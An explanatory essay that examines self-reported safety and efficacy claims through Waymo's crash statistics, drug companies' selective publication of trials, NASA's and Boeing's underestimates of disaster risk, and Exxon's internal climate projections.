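Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive with no one at the wheel, which the law does not require. After the first million, Waymo (2023) argued that a fair human baseline should count only events that people would normally report, and should account for road type, traffic, weather and time of day. Its cars had been in two collisions of that kind. At the human rate of 4.06 per million miles, two or fewer would occur by chance about 23% of the time, so the record at that point was weak evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers.

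The mileage has since grown more than 200-fold. For a paper accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles with human benchmarks for 11 types of crash. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. In its June 2026 update, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles and 82% fewer with any injury, whoever was at fault. The latest figures, for more than 270 million miles through June 2026, are 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any injury.

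The percentages are based on very different numbers of crashes. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports 45 fewer serious crashes and 707 fewer injury crashes. That implies Waymo had about three serious crashes, compared with about 48 for human drivers over the same distance, and about 155 injury crashes, compared with about 860. With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anything from about 82% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer, and at the national average, human drivers would have had only about three over all 270 million of Waymo's miles.

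The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narrative of each Waymo crash in the federal reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They compared the crashes that met this test with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often, so the advantage was much larger in the crashes where Waymo's own driving mattered most.

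TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers roughly 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. That works out to about 64 crashes, compared with the 203 expected of human drivers, a gap far too large to be due to chance. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) lists crash-rate reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had driven little, its rate was slightly higher than human drivers'.

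The institute's 68% is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but it is based on crashes worth reporting, while Waymo's is based on injuries. The institute's figure may understate Waymo's advantage, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would report, while the human figure includes only crashes that police recorded, and many go unreported.

This study was also only partly independent. The researchers chose the baseline and judged the crashes, but Waymo wrote the crash narratives they read and supplied the mileage. They also warn that reading every narrative by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Other companies don't have to disclose their mileage, so the institute could not have done the same study on a company that withheld it.

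### Is Waymo's advantage established?

David Zipper, a transport researcher at the MIT Mobility Initiative, argued in Bloomberg in January 2026 that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. He objects that the trips being compared are not equivalent. The human average includes drunk, exhausted and texting drivers, so it is the wrong benchmark for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver. It also includes old cars, as in Tesla's statistics. Waymo's cars kept to mapped city streets for most of the period. A robotaxi also has no driver to be hurt and sometimes no passengers, so the same collision injures fewer people.

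Waymo's published work addresses some of this. Its safety data page uses human benchmarks for surface streets only, so the comparison excludes highways, which have low crash rates. The number of people on board cannot explain Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag. The company publishes its method and data and invites others to check them, and some of its research, including work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has been peer-reviewed, as Quartz (2026) reported. The IIHS study appeared six months after Zipper's article and reached a similar result with different methods.

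His point about sober drivers is still valid. Suppose, using invented shares, that half of human crashes involved a driver who was drunk, tired or distracted, and that those drivers covered 10% of the miles. The remaining drivers would then crash about 44% less often than the average. A robotaxi with a 68% advantage over the average would still do about 42% better than those drivers, while one with San Francisco's 35% advantage would do slightly worse. A large advantage over the average can therefore remain when robotaxis are compared with sober, alert drivers, but a small one may not. For a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, the average is the better comparison anyway, because the trips they replace include those of bad drivers.

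Insurers have a financial reason to estimate the safety of self-driving cars accurately. An insurer that overestimates it pays out more than it collects, and one that underestimates it can lose customers to a cheaper rival. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety called Waymo's data promising but narrow, and that NAMIC, an association of insurers, wants claims data on how often automated cars crash, who caused the crashes and what the repairs cost before its members charge different rates for automated miles.

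## Drug companies' reports of their own trials

Outsiders who checked Waymo's safety record had to rely on mileage and crash narratives that Waymo supplied. Drug companies also test their own products, but regulators hold results that the companies never submit to journals. Researchers can therefore compare what a company published about a trial with what it told regulators about the same patients, which makes medicine an unusually good field for measuring incentive bias.

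Industry funds an estimated 70% of clinical trials, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024). To sell a drug in the United States, a company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it intends to use in its application, and name the main outcome and method of analysis in advance. After the trial, it reports the results using that method and submits the raw data, which the agency's statisticians analyze themselves. Journals' peer reviewers, including those who assessed Waymo's safety method, usually see only the article that the researchers chose to write.

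### Two versions of the same trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. Companies had tested the drugs against a placebo in 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials (51%) to be positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat the placebo on the main outcome. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) seemed positive.

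Journals published all but one of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, three were reported as disappointing, and 11 were reported as successes. Nine of those 11 articles left out the disappointing main result, and the other two put a better result ahead of it.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. If patients' scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on the drug does better than about 62% of placebo patients at 0.31 and 66% at 0.41.

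Missing trials inflated the average effect more than flattering articles did. In the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15, so leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37. The way the articles presented their results raised it by another 0.04, to 0.41.

The drugs worked better than a placebo by the FDA's figures as well as the journals'. But the sample contains only drugs that the FDA approved, so it cannot show how companies reported trials of drugs that failed altogether. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journal editors had rejected them.

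### Newer antidepressants

Fourteen years later, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2013 (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2022).

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| Positive and published as positive | 37 | 15 |
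| Not positive, according to the FDA | 36 | 15 |
| Not positive and published as such | 3 | 7 |
| Not positive but published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| Not positive and unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| Effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Companies openly reported 47% of the newer drugs' unsuccessful trials, compared with about a tenth of the older drugs'. The inflation in effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Because the newer drugs also had smaller effects, inflation fell proportionally less, from 32% to 21% of the effect size.

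All eight trials that companies hid or misreported tested one of two drugs, vilazodone or desvenlafaxine. Journals published vilazodone's two successful trials and none of its five unsuccessful ones, which raised its apparent effect from 0.16 to 0.28. One desvenlafaxine trial went unpublished, and company employees cited it as "data on file". Two more appeared only in a combined article that changed how patients who dropped out were handled, which turned two failures into one success. The companies behind the other two drugs, which the FDA approved in 2013, published every trial accurately. The improvement is therefore closer to a change at two companies, and the 30 trials shouldn't be counted as independent evidence of it.

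### Who pays for the trial

Most medical studies have no FDA file to compare them with, so researchers check whether results differ by funder. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that made such comparisons. It was published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence.

Industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37). If 40 of every 100 studies with other funding favored a product, about 51 of every 100 industry studies would. Industry studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion, and their conclusions matched their own results only 0.83 times as often. The evidence on side effects was too imprecise to show whether the two groups differed, with a ratio of 1.37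 and a plausible range of 0.64 to 2.93.

The reviewers also compared the studies on standard measures of quality, such as whether they assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of those who left. Industry studies did better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which drug, and the reviewers found no difference on the other measures. Checking the studies against a list of good methods would therefore not have revealed the sponsor's influence.

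Random assignment and blinding make a trial a fair test of its question, but the sponsor still picks the question. A company can compare its drug with a weak competitor, or with a strong one at too low a dose, and it can choose which patients to study. In 2001 a trial backed by Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, found that the herbal remedy St. John's wort did not work for major depression. Critics replied that the patients were seriously depressed and that nobody expected the herb to help them.

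Which outcome a company chooses to report matters too. If a company measures ten unrelated outcomes for a drug that does nothing, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit. The company can then build its article around that one. Someone grading the article may not know about the other nine, and grading articles also misses trials that were never written up.

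### The same drugs with different funders

To separate some of these explanations, Oostrom looked for trials that compared the same drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials that Wyeth did not fund. Three trials prove little, so she assembled 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial than when it was compared with the same drugs without its maker's involvement.

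She found that companies choose weaker competitors for their drugs, which helps to explain the gap in the Cochrane review. That choice can't explain the 49% gap, because she compared only trials that tested the same drugs. Differences in dose, length and patients accounted for only about 4% of the 49% gap, but that estimate is uncertain, and the true share could be nearly half.

Selective publication seems to explain much more. Adding the 77 unpublished trials she could find reduced the gap by 20%. If there were about four trials for every one in her data, and the missing ones resembled the unpublished ones she had seen, the gap would shrink by about 90%. Nobody can check that assumption directly. Editors who prefer exciting results should prefer them whoever paid for the trial, but the link between a good result and publication was much stronger for drugs whose makers were involved, which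 suggests that the selection comes more from companies than from editors.

### How missing trials change the answer

Unpublished trials produce a survivor effect like the one for investment funds. Suppose two companies each run ten trials of equal size. Drug A improves patients' scores by 3 points on average, and its maker publishes all ten trials. Drug B improves scores by 4 points in five trials and not at all in the other five, an average of 2 points. Its maker publishes the five trials that showed improvement and one that didn't.

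A doctor who averages the published trials will estimate Drug B's effect at 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3 points. That is 67% too high, and it makes Drug B look better than Drug A when it is actually worse. Reading more of the published trials will not correct the error, because their average will only get closer to the same wrong number.

The error also varies between drugs in practice. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the share of trials left unpublished ranged from none for Prozac to 60% for Zoloft and 67% for Wellbutrin. In the 2008 comparison, journal articles overstated the effects of individual drugs by 11% to 69%, so doctors could not correct for the bias by discounting every drug's published effect by the same percentage.

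### Registering trials in advance

The main remedy is to make companies announce a trial before anyone knows the result. A 1997 American law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Researchers enter the trial's design and the main outcome it will measure. If the results are never published, the entry remains, and if the published article features a different outcome, a reader can see the change. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. A 2007 law required the sponsors of many trials to register them and post the results.

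*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides evidence that registration changes results. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so about half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

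These were not companies' own trials, though 23 of the later 25 received some money or free drugs from industry. Registration could matter more for companies than for government researchers because companies may have more to hide, or less because they may find more ways around it.

Kaplan and Irvin's data could not show that registration caused the drop, and they did not claim otherwise. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication, so any other change around 2000 could also explain the drop. In Scientific American's *15-Year-Old "Transparency" Effort Seems to Curb Dubious Biomedical Findings*, David Gordon, a director at the heart institute, said that beneficial treatments may have been easier to find in the 1970s, when far more people died of heart disease. The institute was also more closely involved in designing the later trials.

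The timing raises another doubt. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000, and two of those published their results that year. Researchers could not have registered these 18 trials before planning them, though they may have registered them before seeing the results.

The drop also appeared among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and blood clots. Roughly seven of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and one of 21 did afterwards. A change in what trials measured therefore does not explain the drop, although most of the later trials counted such events. More than half of the earlier ones tracked intermediate signs such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which drugs can change more easily than they can prevent deaths.

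The Incidental Economist's *Pre-registration of clinical trials is associated with fewer positive findings* offers a different explanation for the drop, that many drugs help only patients with certain genes, so their average benefit is small in large trials of mixed patients. That may be true, but it would have applied before 2000 as well. The neurologist Steven Novella concluded from the study that at least half of older clinical trials could be false positives. His conclusion assumes that registration caused nearly all of the drop, which the study can't establish.

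Other evidence suggests that registration has a smaller benefit. Oostrom found that the advantage of having a drug's maker involved shrank after 2005 and was smaller among registered trials. Journals published all 22 of the newer antidepressant trials for which Turner and colleagues (2022) list a registry number, though two appeared only in the misleading combined article. Six of the eight trials without a number never appeared in a journal. Five of those six tested vilazodone, so the difference may reflect that drug's history more than the effect of registration.

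In acupuncture, where no company holds a patent on the treatment, registration made no visible difference. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found significant main results in 53% of registered trials and 56% of unregistered ones.

### How well sponsors comply

Registration can only work if researchers do it on time. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 trials in journals of digestive and liver disease from 2017 to 2021. Researchers never registered 50 of them and registered another 63 late, so 31% of the trials began without a public plan.

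Many sponsors also fail to post trial results, although American law generally requires them to do so within a year of a trial's main completion date. In March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results (FDA 2026). The agency found that 29.6% of the trials it considered highly likely to be covered by the law had no posted results, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) and Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026).

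Marty Makary, then the head of the FDA, said that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". But the missing trials include some with public funding, and outsiders can't tell how many of them failed. If half of all trials succeed, about 71% of the posted results would be positive if every missing trial failed, and 50% if sponsors were simply slow with their paperwork.

The law gives sponsors little reason to report trial results quickly. The FDA can fine them up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, about a tenth of the average cost of a late-stage trial. But its public list of violations showed no fines in the previous five years, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The FDA sent its latest letters of noncompliance to Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

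European sponsors do no better. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that sponsors posted results within the European Union's legal deadline for 48% of trials. The European Medicines Agency announced new measures in July 2026 after 20 health groups urged it to act (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*).

Companies do much better with studies that the FDA orders when it approves a drug. In these cases, the agency knows which company must do which study. Companies completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs with such orders and published most of the results, according to a study that RAPS covered in July 2026.

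## NASA's and Boeing's estimates of the risk of a crash

NASA, the American space agency, and Boeing, the aircraft maker, both put the chance of a disaster far too low. Makers of spacecraft and airliners have to estimate the chance of disasters that may not happen for years, whereas a drug company can find out how well its product works by giving it to several hundred patients. AI companies face the same problem as the aircraft makers when they judge the dangers of their own models. NASA is not a company, but it also gained from appearing safe, because it needed money from Congress and sold launches on its Space Shuttle.

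### One in 100,000 or one in 100

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on the 25th flight, in January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

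Both figures can be tested against the flight record. If every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, the chance of no disasters in 135 flights is (1 − *p*)^135, and the chance of exactly one is 135 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^134. For *p* = 1 in 100, these are 26% and 35%, so the chance of two or more is 39%.

| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more | Chance that the first 24 flights all succeed |
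|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.001 | about 1 in a million | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1 in 11,000 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% | 79% |

The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that Bryan O'Connor, who later directed Shuttle operations, gave NASA's estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000, the figure in the middle row. Two losses would be extremely unlikely at either official rate. The engineers' figure is consistent with two losses, but so is any average risk from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 560. Nobody could settle the argument before 1986 because 24 successes in a row were likely at all three rates, as the last column shows.

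The managers had better evidence available. The Shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, and an Air Force range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

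An earlier study for NASA had also found that the boosters, one of which later destroyed Challenger, were the greatest danger. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that the study put their historical failure rate at about 1 in 40, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the lower figures had "no quantitative justification at all".

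### The risk NASA calculated afterwards

In 2011 NASA went back and estimated the risk of each early flight. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) applied the agency's latest risk model, which included what engineers had learned in 30 years, to the Shuttle as it was at each stage. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman 2011) quotes a newspaper report of the results, which put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on the next 16 and about 1 in 90 by the end. A later paper gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. Even the engineers had therefore underestimated the early risk by a factor of about ten.

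These estimates are also NASA's own, made with hindsight, and the early flights provide only a rough test of them. At those rates, NASA would have expected to lose 2.6 Shuttles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of losing one or none was about 25%, so the estimates are plausible but may be somewhat high.

NASA could have avoided most of the error in its managers' estimate with the knowledge it had, although John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle program in 2011, said that "there was no way to know at the time". Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimated that just before Challenger the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found with the knowledge available. If the real risk was 1 in 10, a careful assessment would have given about 1 in 50, which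 is 2,000 times the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

### The software on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner from the 1960s, had larger engines that changed how it handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The plane had two sensors that measured its angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots cut the power to the stabilizer.

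Boeing rated this failure "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". A catastrophic failure is one expected to kill several people and normally destroy the plane. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, says that the failure of a single part should not lead to a catastrophe. The lower rating therefore allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor.

The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing expected pilots to recognize the problem and deal with it within about four seconds, the reaction time assumed in FAA guidance for any runaway stabilizer. An international panel of regulators later looked for studies supporting the guidance and found none.

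Boeing's own simulator test had contradicted the assumption in 2012. One of two test pilots, helped by a colleague, dealt with the failure in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the rating, since some pilots might not recognize the problem quickly enough, but Boeing kept it at "hazardous".

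One slow pilot out of two is too small a sample to show how often pilots would be slow, but both were professional test pilots in a planned test. Airline crews would also face a harder problem, because a broken sensor sets off several other warnings and false readings of speed and altitude. The American accident investigators found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all of these at once.

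### Boeing's staff as the regulator's checkers

The FAA allows some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, to check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. They know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them. In December 2015, one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Colleagues later decided that MCAS did not need to be redesigned, because crews would be able to manage such a failure.

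From 2015 to 2018, Boeing recorded in six internal documents that a pilot reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic. At least four authorized representatives worked on these documents or received copies. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing could find no record of sending the documents to the agency. The FAA apparently never saw the most important test result, whereas the FDA's statisticians reanalyze a drug company's raw data.

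FAA engineers also paid little attention to MCAS because Boeing had first described it as a small change to an existing system. Boeing did not update its certification plans when it later extended MCAS to work at lower speeds. A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided, but no violation of the rules.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its judgments of Boeing and the FAA are harsh. But its account of the simulator test comes from Boeing's emails and documents, and Boeing's lawyer confirmed that the company had no record of sharing them.

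### Fifteen more crashes

On October 29, 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to stop a runaway stabilizer, without mentioning MCAS. On December 3 it completed an estimate that, if Boeing never fixed the software, a fleet of 4,800 planes would have 15.4 more fatal accidents over about 45 years (Marco News, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal*, 2019). Peter DeFazio, the congressman who led the House investigation, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer.

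The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another faulty sensor triggered MCAS, killing 157 people.

The estimate was alarming, but probably still too low. If each of the 4,800 planes had flown for 25 years, 15.4 crashes would mean that a plane had, on average, about a 1 in 7,800 chance of crashing each year. Airlines were flying fewer than 400 MAXes at the time, so the chance of a crash in the 19 weeks between the two accidents would have been less than 2%. The second crash could have been very bad luck, but an error in the estimate is more likely.

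Its weakest part was again an assumption about pilots. FlightGlobal (2019) reports that the FAA assumed only 1% of crews would fail to respond correctly to the fault. The predicted number of crashes rises in proportion to this rate, so a rate of 10% would have given 154. American investigators examined three flights on which the fault had occurred, and two of them crashed. The third was on the Lion Air plane the day before its crash. The assumption about pilots was not cautious, although an FAA spokesman said that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they use the most cautious assumptions, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*.

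Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's. This agreement is weak support for the FAA's analysis, because both would be wrong if they relied on the same mistaken assumption. Boeing also underestimated how long the repair would take. In November 2018 one of its officials told American Airlines pilots that the new software might take six weeks, but the MAX was still grounded when the House committee reported 22 months later.

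### Why the estimates were wrong

Estimates of rare disasters usually multiply the chances of several smaller failures, which works only if the failures are independent. If a sensor fails once in a million flights and pilots mishandle the failure 1 time in 100, the risk of a crash is 1 in 100 million. But if the failure also sets off so many alarms that half of crews get confused and mishandle it, the risk is 1 in 2 million. Boeing officials described MCAS and a trained pilot as parts of one system, with the pilot as the backup, but the same failure that required the pilot to step in also made the pilot less likely to respond correctly.

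Benjamin and colleagues found that standard methods trace well how the failures of separate parts combine, but often miss unexpected ways one part can damage another. On Challenger, hot gas leaked through a rubber O-ring seal in a booster and reached the fuel tank. On Columbia, a piece of foam broke off the tank and punctured the wing. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, add that human mistakes cause most failures in spaceflight, while risk calculations deal mainly with hardware.

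NASA also treated past success as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring would fail only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He wrote that a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, because its design has already failed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that, the night before the flight, the engineers who built the boosters advised against launching below 53°F, and managers launched anyway.

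NASA also changed its definition of failure. Under the rule it had borrowed from the FAA, a cracked turbine blade in a Shuttle main engine counted as a failure. After engineers found many cracked blades, NASA began to count only blades that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the "normalization of deviance". She concluded that the managers sincerely believed they were following the rules. Feynman suggested that they either wanted to assure the government of success to keep its money coming, or believed their own figures and had lost touch with their engineers. Jones emphasizes money, and argues that the Shuttle was unpopular and NASA had to inflate its promises to save it. These explanations are compatible, because people more easily believe a figure that protects their program.

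NASA's managers, who were further from the technical evidence than its engineers, put the chance of a Shuttle main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, while the engineers who reported to them put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Technical knowledge alone did not make people pessimistic, since the engineers whose company sold the engines were much more confident than those whose agency bought them. At Boeing, Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor. He learned about the ten-second test only while preparing for his interview with the committee.

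A period without accidents can mislead analysts as well as managers. A study for NASA just after Challenger put the chance of an accident at 1 in 78 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times. By 1998, a new assessment put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 234, Benjamin and colleagues report. Around the same time, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a regulation. More debris then hit the Shuttle, which they say raised the total risk by about 80%. After Columbia, the record was two losses in 113 flights, or 1 in 57, according to the New York Times (2005).

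### What risk analysis got right

Shuttle managers arrived at their figure of 1 in 100,000 by disregarding a risk analysis that had correctly identified the boosters as a danger, so the case for these methods is stronger than that figure suggests. After Challenger, NASA began to use such analysis regularly. Hamlin argues that it is most valuable for finding the largest dangers, so that engineers can fix those first. The calculated risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, when nobody had dealt with the main dangers, and it fell sharply only after the two accidents had revealed them.

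The nuclear industry offers a second test. The Reactor Safety Study, a detailed assessment from the 1970s, predicted that an American reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 years, and cores had melted in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right for all reactors, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been only 4%. Benjamin and colleagues attribute two of the three to causes the study didn't cover, such as operators' mistakes. An error of a factor of four is still much smaller than the Shuttle managers' error of a factor of several thousand.

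Analysts can also be far too pessimistic. One NASA analysis gave the Apollo moon program less than a 5% chance of success. Jones reports that NASA's administrator feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Astronauts then landed on the moon in six of seven attempts, which would be about a one-in-ten-million result if each attempt had a 5% chance. Managers therefore had some reason to distrust such calculations when they designed the Shuttle. Jones thinks Apollo engineers were so careful because they feared the danger. If so, the warning helped to prevent failures.

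### How airlines became safe

Passenger flying became extremely safe despite the MAX's very bad record. After the second crash, the FAA told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that the risk of a fatal airline accident in the United States had fallen by 94% since 1997, and that one passenger had died in the previous ten years, in more than 90 million flights. These figures leave out both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines, but flying was also very safe worldwide. Creedy's *2019 still one of aviation's safest years despite 737 MAX* (2020) reports only ten fatal accidents and 44 deaths in 2017, counting both passenger and cargo flights.

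Crashes are so rare that the airline industry has to learn from smaller events. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses. The FAA generally does not punish people for unintentional violations that they report promptly, and anyone can read the reports with the names removed. Researchers cannot calculate an accident rate from the reports, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, but the reports can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone.

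Crash investigators are also independent of the companies and the regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot write rules or fine anyone, but it publishes its findings and can criticize the FAA, as it did over the assumptions about MAX pilots. Its investigators therefore publicly test a manufacturer's estimate after every American crash, and foreign investigators do the same abroad.

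The FAA had already received evidence against Boeing's design. CNN counted at least 216 reports to the agency since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Anyone estimating how often MCAS might receive a false reading could have used these reports.

An incomplete report also contributed to the Lion Air crash. The day before, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS on the same plane. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, and this let them land safely in Jakarta. The captain reported the warnings he had seen but not that the crew had cut the power, so the next crew took off without knowing about it.

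## Fossil fuel companies on global warming and the cost of regulation

Boeing had a test result that its regulator apparently never saw. The oil company Exxon had accurate forecasts of global warming, some of them published, but spent years arguing in public that such forecasts were impossible. The electricity industry may have exaggerated a forecast to resist a new rule, though by less than officials later claimed.

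### How researchers scored Exxon's projections

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), collected 32 internal company documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers that company scientists had written or co-written. ExxonMobil had posted some of the documents, and journalists and researchers had found others. Of these 104 documents and papers, they could use only the 12 that gave both a projection of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels it assumed. These were seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003, with 16 projections in all. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 projections, usually with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

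The researchers compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication until 2019 or the projection's last year, whichever came first. In the first test, a projection passed if its warming per decade matched the measurements within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 passed (63%). But a projection can miss because its author guessed wrongly how much fuel people would burn, even if the climate model is sound. The second test therefore measured warming relative to the extra heat that the gases trapped, and 12 of the 16 passed (75%). Some graphs showed several scenarios from one model. If each graph or table counts only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test (83%).

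On average, the company's projections implied warming of 0.20°C per decade. An earlier study of 18 academic and government projections, published between 1970 and 2007, found an average of 0.19°C. The company's projections had an average skill score of 67%, compared with 69% for the academic ones. A score of 100% means a perfect match, and zero means the projection did no better than assuming no warming.

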